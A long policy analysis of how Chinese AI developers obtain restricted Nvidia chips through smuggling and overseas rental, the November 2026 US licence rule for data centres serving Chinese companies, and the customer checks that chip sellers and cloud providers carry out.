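Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, made the July 2026 accusation against Moonshot. He identified the hardware as GB300s, a type of Blackwell, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond. The later analysis matched K3 to the GB200 or GB300, which supports his account of the hardware.

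The newest models from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu that Unemployment Labs could test still matched Nvidia's older Hopper generation. Tencent reportedly leases Blackwell chips in Japan and Australia, but it may use them to run finished models or to train ones it has not published, and the method would not detect either use.

### Evidence of military use

The strongest evidence comes from the buyers' own paperwork. C4ADS found records of at least 56 restricted chips, and Northwestern Polytechnical University issued a notice for two H200s. In January 2024, Reuters reported on tender documents in which a People's Liberation Army unit sought three A100s and an H100.

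Such documents name the buyer and the chip, but a tender doesn't prove delivery, and a university with defence ties also does civilian research. The quantities are also small. Fifty-six chips fill seven servers, which is enough for tasks such as adapting an existing model to recognise vehicles in satellite pictures, but far too few to train a leading language model.

US prosecutors describe much larger quantities, but no court has tested their claims about Shuwei Shao's missile-parts company or the military ties of Megaspeed's customers. Greg Lui of Earthmade Computer allegedly sold servers to the Chinese government, which has many civilian uses for them. Willy Sun's guilty plea is stronger evidence of a smuggling conspiracy than of how the final customers used the servers.

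The weakest lead concerns DeepSeek. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the United States nearly blacklisted the company for helping China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Even if DeepSeek did help them, it may not have used smuggled chips to do so. None of these sources traces a smuggled chip to a particular weapon or operation.

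### What Chinese developers say about shortage

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the gap depended only on computing power, doubling it would mean Moonshot gets about half its computing power abroad. The forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which had not happened when the story appeared on 26 November.

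Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed a November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. One source blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation, and said the new US limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of the size. The company says a new design makes GLM-5.4 perform like a much larger model.

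When DeepSeek released V4, it said the Pro version would cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller Flash version because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Digital Pakistan. A month later it made a 75% discount on Pro permanent. DeepSeek did not confirm whether having more Huawei chips had made the discount possible, so scarcity may not have been the only reason for the original price.

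### The case for legal sales and the case for tighter controls

Opponents of the controls argue that Chinese companies get the chips anyway, so American firms lose sales and smugglers profit. They also expect the controls to strengthen Nvidia's Chinese rivals. In early 2026, Nvidia head Jensen Huang and White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that selling China advanced chips gives Huawei less reason to redouble its efforts. Nvidia also stands to earn billions from such sales. Huang has said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's models came out first on Huawei's chips. Developers around the world would then have a reason to write software for Huawei's hardware.

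Supporters of the controls draw the opposite conclusion from the same smuggling. Saif Khan, a National Security Council official under President Biden, said that reliance on smuggled Blackwells "underscores their massive shortfall of domestically produced AI chips", and that H200 sales would be "a lifeline". On this view, buyers would not pay up to twice the normal price for chips without a warranty if they had a good alternative. When investigators break up a smuggling ring, the remaining supply becomes more expensive.

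### How much the leaks add

ChinaTalk's median estimates give China about 1.36 million H100e in Chinese-made and legally imported chips at the end of 2025, plus another 1.48 million in smuggled and rented chips. The total equals about a seventh of the 20 million H100e that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Even at the low ends of the estimated ranges, smuggling and rental would add almost 60% to China's other computing power. The controls have therefore limited China much less than the chip rules suggest. But about 70% of the extra capacity was rented, mostly lawfully, so better policing of smugglers could have affected less than a third of it.

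The claim that smuggling is a poor substitute for open trade is well supported, at least for quantity. In six months, companies asked for US licences to ship 3.4 million chips to China, more than seven times Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled in two years. Some applications may overlap, and buyers may have asked for more than they would have bought. Even so, Washington approved 879,000 chips, nearly twice Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

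Cost is a less certain obstacle. Unemployment Labs estimates that the largest of the clusters it studied would cost $150 million to $200 million at ordinary prices. At black-market prices the buyer would pay at least $75 million more, a serious expense for a start-up but not for ByteDance. A company that rents avoids most of this premium. The effect of lacking Nvidia's support is also hard to judge. ChinaTalk doubted that large clusters of smuggled chips would work well without it, but if the official was right about Inner Mongolia, DeepSeek managed with at least a thousand or so of them.

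Training a competitive model takes relatively few chips. Unemployment Labs estimates that Moonshot trained K3 on 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells over two to three months. At 2.5 H100e each, that is about 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power. Unemployment Labs estimated five training runs, and the top of its range for all five together is a tenth of that median. These estimates cover only the final runs, and developers need many more chips for experiments and for serving customers. Enforcement would have to stop nearly all smuggling and renting to prevent developers from training a few strong models, but stopping much less would make releases rarer and limit how many people can use the models.

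### What happened when Washington allowed or banned sales

The H20 ban of April 2025 may have increased smuggling, but the timing does not prove it. If legal sales undercut smugglers, the illicit market should have shrunk when Washington allowed the H20 or H200 and grown when it banned them. Smugglers were already busy in 2024, while the H20 was legal, because one H100 gave a buyer who wanted to train models more than six times the processing power of an H20. The Financial Times found at least $1 billion of illicit sales in the three months after the ban. But the B200 was also becoming widely available then, and smugglers had probably arranged some of these deals before the ban, since the alleged Supermicro shipments began within weeks of it.

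The smuggled chips only partly replaced the H20s. ChinaTalk estimates that China had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, adding the computing power of roughly 40,000 H100s each quarter. The chips in the Financial Times investigation had the computing power of about 44,000 H100s, which would have made up for the lost training capacity. But their combined memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models, was less than a sixth of that of the H20s bought in a quarter.

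The H200 decision of January 2026 has not tested the argument, because Beijing held back many of the licensed chips. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered the mainland by November. American approval alone therefore cannot drive smugglers out of business or keep Chinese buyers loyal to Nvidia.

### Whether the controls have helped Huawei

Chinese chip makers have gained ground since the chip controls began in 2022. According to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), Nvidia once had 90% of China's AI chip market, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50%. But China's effort to develop its own AI hardware predates the controls. Beijing named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, and Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019.

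Huawei made some of its AI chips by evading the controls. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than two million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei's shell companies after US rules barred such work. TSMC says it complied with the rules. ChinaTalk estimates that China had acquired 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, which use two. Those chips needed 1.9 million dies, so TSMC may have supplied most of them.

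Without TSMC, Huawei depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, where fewer than half of the chips reportedly worked in mid-2025, compared with 90% at TSMC. Huawei was reportedly aiming to ship about 750,000 of its newer Ascend 950 series in 2026, and demand could exceed that, according to domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race*. By Huawei's specifications, each chip has about half an H100's processing power, so the full target equals about 375,000 H100e, less than Epoch AI's median estimate of 480,000 for smuggling in 2025 alone.

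As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, legal Nvidia sales would take little business from it. Those sales could matter more once Huawei can meet demand and developers have to choose which chips to write software for. Huang's warning about DeepSeek concerns that choice. V4 partly supports his warning because it runs on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek apparently began work on V4 using Blackwells. Blablová and Rahman found that Chinese teams often ran models on Huawei's chips and saved their Nvidia chips for training.

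### Whether the controls have preserved America's lead

DeepSeek's technical report put V4 about three to six months behind the best American models. Supporters of the controls can argue that the gap would otherwise have closed, while opponents can argue that years of restrictions set Chinese developers back only a few months. The evidence does not show which side is right, because computing power is only one cause of the gap. Gordon points out that Chinese developers also learned to train models more efficiently because computing power was scarce, and American companies accuse several of them of narrowing the gap through distillation.

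If the United States does cut off rented chips, the timing of Moonshot's next major model could provide a clearer test of how much they matter. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026 and usually releases a major model every six months. If the next one arrives on schedule, the loss of foreign capacity will have mattered less than the company feared.

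## The US licence rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies

The rule that threatens Moonshot's rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS announced it. A company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies if the customers have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or another D:5 country, such as North Korea. A separate requirement covers chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, even if no Chinese customer will use them.

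The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to enforce the rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which applies before the public can comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may then change the text.

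### Earlier attempts to restrict remote access

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could have bought chips with few limits, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and the embargoed countries would have stayed barred. The rule also placed controls on the parameters of some advanced AI models.

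Chip companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November rule formally removes most of that text but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

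Congress tried a more direct approach with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control the use of a chip over a network as it controls a shipment. The House passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, the second by 369 votes to 22. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. It will lapse if it has not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

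Without that law, BIS had to regulate remote access through its power over goods. For years it had held that renting out computing power was not an export. The new rule keeps much of that position and instead restricts the chips used to provide the service. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, describes this as a material narrowing of the old exemption.

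### What the sender has to know

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), bases the licence requirement on what the company sending the chips knows when it ships them. Knowledge has its usual meaning in the EAR, so awareness of a high probability is enough. In the INF Tech deal, for example, the server builder Aivres had found the Chinese customer before Indosat bought the racks. A seller in that position today would plainly know about the customer and would need a licence before shipping to Jakarta.

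The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so the licence requirement still applies when access goes through an intermediary. If a Japanese company leases a cluster and passes the capacity on to Tencent, Tencent still counts as the customer. But a server builder may see only the Japanese company's name, so BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. A seller has not broken the rule if it has done this and still has no reason to suspect a Chinese user.

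The rule also applies to what a data centre does with its chips after delivery, and the data centre usually knows more about its customers than the seller does. Suppose an Indonesian cloud company buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, loses the contract and offers the chips to a Chinese developer. The original seller did nothing wrong, but the change of use counts as an in-country transfer, so the cloud company needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original export.

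BIS also closed off an exemption for foreign-made products with little US content. Under the *de minimis* rules, such products normally fall outside the EAR if controlled US content makes up no more than 25% of their value, or 10% for the most heavily sanctioned countries. A manufacturer could otherwise have installed US-origin chips in a large foreign-made system and argued that the chips were a small part of its price. The new rule covers the chips regardless of the system they are installed in.

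BIS will review applications case by case, so it may let a foreign cloud company install B200s in Osaka and rent them to a Chinese company, even though it applies a presumption of refusal if that Chinese company wants to buy the same chips for a data centre in Shanghai. The rule could therefore reduce renting drastically or only slightly, depending on how officials use their discretion.

### The threshold in chips

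A licence is necessary only if the data centre gives these customers access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The number of chips is the threshold divided by the TPP of one chip:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 | 300 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 |
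| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 574 | 72 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 42 |

The threshold applies to the combined TPP of all the chips a data centre rents to Chinese companies, even if the chips are different models. A data centre that rents them 400 H100s (6.3 million TPP) and 200 B200s (7.2 million TPP) needs a licence, although neither group would reach the threshold alone. Chips that serve other customers do not count, so a site with 50,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a licence under this part of the rule.

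Every documented lease of known size is far above the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips have about seven times the permitted computing power, and the 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would have more than a hundred times the permitted amount.

A Chinese company that stayed just below the threshold could still train older or smaller models and adapt existing ones, but it would find it very hard to train a new leading model at a single site. With 760 H100s, a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about five months, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. Unemployment Labs thinks Moonshot trained K3 on 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells in two to three months. On 333 B200s, that run would take between one and just over two years.

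TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long the customer uses the chips. A company that rents 5,000 H100s for a week exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though the second gets about seven times as much computing done.

### Several customers and several sites

The threshold is an "aggregate", which suggests that a data centre must add up the computing power it supplies to all its Chinese customers. Three customers with 300 H100s each would then have 14.2 million TPP together and push the site over the limit. But BIS also describes the control as applying to computing power supplied to "an entity", and Wiley uses the same wording. If each customer had its own allowance, none of the three would come near it, and a large data centre could serve dozens of Chinese companies without a licence. The first reading fits the purpose of the rule much better,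 and a cautious operator would follow it until BIS says otherwise.

Operators also have to add together the computing power of data centres that are "linked", which Morrison Foerster explains as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose the 900 H100s are spread evenly over three sites in Johor, so that each site supplies 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold. The operator needs a licence only if it runs the three as one system and moves work between them, because it then has to count all 14.2 million.

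Large cloud companies commonly connect their sites so that one can take over when another is busy or breaks down. Such a company could exceed the limit with a few Chinese customers in each country. The law firm suggests that these companies consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest. It expects the method of adding up sites to be a major subject of the public comments.

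### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which video a social media user sees next. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. TikTok's operations in Singapore could benefit, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose apps constantly make such choices for users abroad.

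The exception is difficult to apply because an H100 can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night. Demand for recommendations falls when fewer people are awake, so even an honest operator will have spare capacity at some hours. Modern recommenders can also use the same type of neural network as language models, which makes it harder to tell the two apart from power use or network traffic. To rely on the exception with confidence, a cloud company would have to look more closely at what its customer runs than most providers do now.

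### Ninety days for existing services

Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The grace period does not cover new shipments, though chips already on their way may qualify for a separate 30-day exemption. Operators must hold the licence by the deadline, so a slow review could force them to suspend a customer even if BIS later approves the application.

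If the operator carries on without a licence, it will "face future export restrictions". BIS probably threatens this rather than a fine or prosecution because its power over goods is limited. When a lease continues, nobody ships a chip or changes how it is used, so it is harder to find a transfer that the EAR would control. BIS can still stop the operator from getting more chips, which is a serious threat to a cloud company that plans to expand, but less so to one that built a single cluster for a single Chinese customer.

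BIS and some outside lawyers also disagree about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions on this "significant but contestable". BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says those controls already require a licence to export chips "for" companies with Chinese parents. If "for" includes servers that a cloud company bought to fill a Chinese customer's order, some of the best-known leases may have needed a licence all along.

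The cloud companies' best defence is BIS's own advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, from which Wiley concludes that US export controls did not bar such access before November. The opinions strongly protect an ordinary cloud provider that already had its servers when a Chinese customer approached it. They offer less protection to a company that imported a cluster specifically for a Chinese customer, because they concerned the service, and BIS could argue that the shipment was a separate matter. This matters because the US government generally has five years to bring an export case.

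### Licences for five more countries

The second part of the rule now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, which BIS considers to present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP applies only to the data-centre control, so even a Malaysian university that wants a single server with eight H100s may need a licence. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

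Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier system that favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google over local and other foreign operators. The exemption has a security rationale, since US authorities can more easily get records from an American company and punish it, but it also gives American companies a commercial advantage, whether or not that was intended.

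American companies are still subject to the data-centre control. Oracle can bring chips to Johor for its own use under the exemption, but it needs a licence if it knows that ByteDance's use there will exceed the threshold.

The list of five countries fits only some of the evidence on smuggling. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand appear repeatedly in US court papers, and Indonesia hosts the INF Tech cluster. The reason for including Brazil is less clear. TikTok plans a large data centre there, but none of the prosecutions described above involves the country. The list omits India, although C4ADS found restricted chips passing through it, and Japan, despite the Tencent lease in Osaka and the alleged order of 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. A smuggler who loses the Malaysian route could try India or Japan next.

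A third part of the rule requires chip factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the designer can show otherwise. BIS has also reduced the ways designers in certain countries can do so. This addresses schemes like the one in which Huawei's shell companies obtained processor dies from TSMC.

### Reactions in Asia and Washington

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called the rule an "important step" in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that shares in MN Holdings, one of several Malaysian companies that depend on data-centre construction, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November. That was the low point of one day's trading, so it reflects investors' initial alarm more than the rule's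 lasting effect on these companies.

Data-centre companies mainly wanted to know what the rule meant. Serene Nah, who runs the American operator Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific business, said it was "still an interim rule" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). In Malaysia, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for clearer guidance and help with the licensing requirements.

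None of the Southeast Asian governments promised to resist the rule outright. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country did not want to be a hub for sending such goods to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government could help the United States check how companies in Singapore use their chips, but repeated that it does not enforce other countries' export controls. He expected the effect on trade to be manageable. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Nvidia has attributed 22% of its chip revenue to Singapore, but only about 1% of the chips are used there and the rest go straight to other countries. Wong was more worried about the small share that Singapore's own companies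 and data centres need.

Malaysia has more at stake, with 117 approved data-centre projects. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply, but wanted Washington to clarify the position on licences and on services to third parties. Two weeks later he told parliament that his officials did not know who was importing the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) quotes him as asking, "How do they expect us to enforce". He has asked Washington for a list of the importers.

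On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He ruled out a ban on Chinese or other foreign companies that wanted to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. The November rule does not require such a ban, because it governs where American technology goes. But BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Malaysia and the United States could easily disagree about what counts as tolerating evasion.

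China objected most strongly. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of applying US law beyond US borders, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said it would take unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

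### Where the rule may fail

The simplest way for a Chinese company to stay within the rule is to rent less than the threshold at each of many data centres. Ten unlinked data centres with 330 B200s each would together give it 3,300 chips, more than Moonshot apparently used to train K3. The company could serve its users and run separate experiments almost as well from these sites as from one large one. Training a single large model across all ten would be much harder over ordinary long-distance connections. If the operators improved those connections for this purpose, their sites might count as linked data centres. It is less clear whether they would count as linked if they have different owners and only the customer's software joins them.

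A Chinese company could also conceal who it is, as prosecutors say smugglers have done for years. A front company can rent chips as well as buy them, and renting doesn't require getting goods past customs. Some arrangements may not require deception. The test is based on a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, so a start-up founded in Singapore by Chinese engineers, with no parent company in China, might count as Singaporean. A Chinese investor with a minority stake would not normally count as the ultimate parent. Once someone has trained a model abroad, a copy of the model file is equally useful in China whether or not the lease was lawful. The AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model parameters might have applied to some of these files, but BIS has removed those controls.

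The chips already abroad are probably the largest short-term gap. ChinaTalk estimates that by the end of 2025 Chinese companies were renting computing power equivalent to about a million H100 chips, and that hardware will remain useful for years. BIS has no live record of who uses it, and Malaysia's government does not know who imported the chips on its territory. Officials may not learn that a lease has continued past February unless a customer, an employee or a rival reports it.

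BIS can punish operators it catches. In November it put Megaspeed and six affiliated companies on the Entity List over suspected diversion, and Malaysia told its data centres not to host them or rent them capacity. Without a licence, the listed companies cannot lawfully replace chips that burn out. But their existing clusters would shrink slowly, and a Chinese customer could keep using them if the operator and its landlord were willing.

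## Customer checks by chip sellers and cloud providers

Whether a sale needs a licence often depends on what the seller knows about the customer. Under the November rule, a server builder that ships to a Japanese data centre needs a licence if it knows the site will supply Chinese companies with more than the permitted computing power. Because this test gives sellers a reason not to ask, US rules treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

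### What counts as knowledge

Under BIS's definition, a person knows something if they are certain of it or aware that it is highly probable. Investigators can infer this awareness if the person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. The standard has been part of the EAR since 1996, and American anti-bribery law has used it since 1988, according to NYU's compliance blog. In both fields, a company may put an agent or reseller between itself and the offence, then claim not to have known what that party was doing.

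Under BIS's know-your-customer guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a seller first looks for red flags in the information it receives in the normal course of business. If it finds none, it can generally rely on what the customer says. Otherwise, it has to ask about the end user, the use or the destination and decide whether the answers explain the red flag. If they don't, it should refuse the order or submit the details to BIS, for example in a licence application.

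A company may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods will go. BIS usually treats such a policy as a reason for a harsher penalty. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, even if the compliance department never hears of it. BIS could in principle use this against Supermicro if the allegations about Liaw and Chang are true, although prosecutors have not charged the company.

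The guidance does not change the regulations, so failing to follow it is not an offence in itself. But if the chips later turn up in China, an unexplained red flag can help show that the seller knew they were going there.

### The main red flags

The general guidance lists 29 red flags, several of which concern chip-making equipment or military goods. In May 2025, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* added 11 for AI chips. The table groups the most relevant ones.

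| Subject | General red flags | Added in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Little business background; offers cash when the terms call for financing | Received no advanced chips before October 2022, or many more since then |
| Address | Freight forwarder as final destination | Home, virtual office or lawyer's office; address close to that of a blacklisted party |
| Business | Product does not fit the buyer's line of business | Little or no online presence |
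| Owner | Managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List | Buyer will not say where its ultimate parent has its headquarters |
| Delivery | Vague dates or an abnormal route | Unknown installation address |
| Data centre | Buyer declines routine installation or maintenance | Site cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space |
| Cloud users | None currently in effect | Provider cannot confirm that its users have no headquarters in China |

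The two new flags about a buyer's history cover almost everyone in the business. To avoid both, a customer must have bought advanced chips before October 2022 and not greatly increased its purchases since. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and most companies that now rent out AI chips started or expanded after that. The flags give a seller grounds to ask questions but do little to distinguish a smuggler from an ordinary start-up. The flag about power and space is more useful, because an electricity supply is harder for a front company to fake than a business plan.

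The flag about cloud users was unusual because renting chips to Chinese companies was still generally lawful in May 2025. It required the seller to find out more, especially whether those users might train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but did not forbid the sale. BIS also suggested that cloud providers sign a statement that they were not giving Chinese companies access to advanced chips for training. Ten months later the Wall Street Journal reported the plan to install 36,000 B200s in Malaysia for ByteDance, so the guidance evidently did not end such deals.

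Two general flags have no effect at present. Under the first, cloud providers were meant to ask whether foreign customers would export certain AI models they trained, but this flag relied on a control over model parameters that BIS removed in November 2026. The second applies when a seller knows that a foreign customer has an owner on the Entity List. It requires the seller to find out the size of the owner's stake or, if it can't, to obtain any licence the rules require. BIS suspended this duty in November 2025, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Sellers of advanced chips still have to ask about ownership, because the chip rules separately restrict companies with parents in China.

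### One order from start to finish

Suppose a new cloud company in Manila orders 250 servers with eight H100s each. Sellers need a licence for every such shipment to some countries, but not to the Philippines, so the seller has to decide whether this customer or its plans for the servers make a licence necessary.

The seller first establishes who the customer is by asking for the business licence, registration number, address and directors' names, and screening them against the Entity List and other US blacklists. This will find a company that is already listed, but a shell company set up last month can pass with genuine papers because no government has had time to list it. A recent founding date is a warning sign, but many honest start-ups are just as new.

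Next, the seller traces the customer's ownership. If a holding company in Singapore owns the Manila firm, the seller looks up that company's shareholders, and continues until it reaches the ultimate parent. Commercial screening services can search corporate records in many countries, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that the services are only as reliable as their data. If the search ends in a country that keeps shareholders' names secret, or with someone who holds the shares for another person, the seller may have to rely on what the customer says about who owns it.

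A buyer's line of business is easy to check. That check should immediately rule out an estate agency that orders AI servers, but it reveals little about a cloud company, which has an obvious reason to buy 2,000 chips. The seller should therefore ask who will rent them. A new company that spends tens of millions of dollars on servers will often have signed customers already, and the seller can ask to see the contracts. If Chinese companies will use more than about 760 of the H100s, the sale needs a licence.

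The servers would draw about 2.5 megawatts, not counting the power for cooling. BIS recommends that the seller get a written statement from the data centre confirming that the customer may operate there and that the site can run the machines. It also recommends that the seller visit the site or have an independent auditor confirm the statement. The seller should find the data centre's contact details independently, since a smuggler could fake the statement and have someone pose as the data centre to confirm it.

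BIS singles out sites of 10 megawatts or more for extra scrutiny, but a data centre a tenth of that size can exceed the licence threshold that BIS set in 2026. A site with 760 H100s would exceed it, yet its 95 servers need about 1 megawatt before cooling. A seller that carefully checked only the largest sites would miss such a data centre.

Before delivery, the customer certifies that it will follow the EAR and pass the same obligations on to anyone who buys the servers from it. After delivery, the seller has few ways to check whether the customer complies. If the seller's engineers install the servers, they at least see them running. A later repair request from another country is a warning sign that the seller must resolve before helping, because servicing illegally exported goods can break the law. A smuggler can avoid this scrutiny by using one of the independent repair shops in Shenzhen.

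Resellers make all these checks harder, partly because a dishonest one can give satisfactory answers to every question. BIS suggests that a buyer who plans to resell should name the next customer, but a reseller that buys for stock may not have one yet. In that case, only the reseller will know who the user is.

FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, took the first Supermicro charges as proof that industry self-policing had failed and called for stronger due diligence laws. Such laws could help with careless sellers, but less so when a seller's own staff help forge the evidence, as prosecutors allege happened at Supermicro.

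### The 2024 proposal for American cloud providers

A large cloud provider may have far more customers than a server builder, and many sign up online. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed that American providers verify the identity of every foreign customer. The proposal covered infrastructure as a service, the rental of servers on which customers run their own software. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers check customers, and to tell the Commerce Department when a foreigner used their machines to train a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks.

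The proposal implemented one order that President Trump signed in January 2021 and another that President Biden signed in October 2023, rather than using export control law. The orders relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency, in this case over foreign cyberattacks. BIS argued that hackers could rent American servers under false names, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. The proposal would also have let the Commerce Secretary restrict or ban accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in countries where such abuse was common.

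Biden's order provisionally set the reporting threshold for training runs at 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster above a certain size. Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a provider would not have had to report it. The reports would have covered the very largest projects but missed most of the training Chinese companies were doing at the time.

Many of the objections date from 2021, when the department received 21 comments on an outline of the identity checks. Providers usually required only an email address and a means of payment, and most commenters expected that doing more would be expensive. Some warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. A provider also has to check its American customers to some extent to know which customers are foreign, which adds to the cost.

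Other commenters worried about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law. BIS replied that these laws either did not protect the information it wanted or allowed exceptions. It also offered to exempt providers with good programmes against abuse. Some commenters thought the effort would fail because experienced hackers could get past identity checks. The technology think tank ITIF supported the aim but likewise called the measures ineffective in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024).

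Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University, supported the identity checks despite their limits. But they advised BIS to delay the reports on AI training until allied countries had agreed to similar rules.

The proposal seems to have stalled. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry on the federal rule-tracking website FR Tracker, showed no matching final rule as of February 2026. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked Biden's order, the basis for the training reports, but left his own 2021 order in place.

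Even if it had taken effect, the proposal would have done little about the best-known Chinese leases, because it covered American providers and foreign resellers of their services, while Datasection and Indosat owned their chips. The November 2026 rule covers such companies because its coverage depends on the chips used. It does not require providers to verify every foreign customer, but a provider needs to know who its customers are to tell whether it needs a licence.

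### Data centres with advance approval

BIS has also tried rewarding data centres that submit to closer checks. Under its validated end-user programme, an approved foreign company can receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* reports that the agency opened the programme to AI data centres on 2 October 2024, except in China, North Korea and the other D:5 countries.

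An applicant may have to give the US government a list of its current and potential customers, describe any dealings with blacklisted organisations, and explain who can enter the building or log in to the machines. The applicant's own government must give assurances that the technology will be safe. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments decide on applications together. They can require on-site inspections, exclude people who work for blacklisted organisations, and limit how much computing power the site supplies to countries of concern.

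The operator of an approved data centre may move chips only to another of its own approved sites. Every six months, it must report what chips it holds, how it is using them, who its customers are and what they do. BIS has no comparable record for most data centres. Because the operator writes the reports, BIS still needs inspections to verify them.

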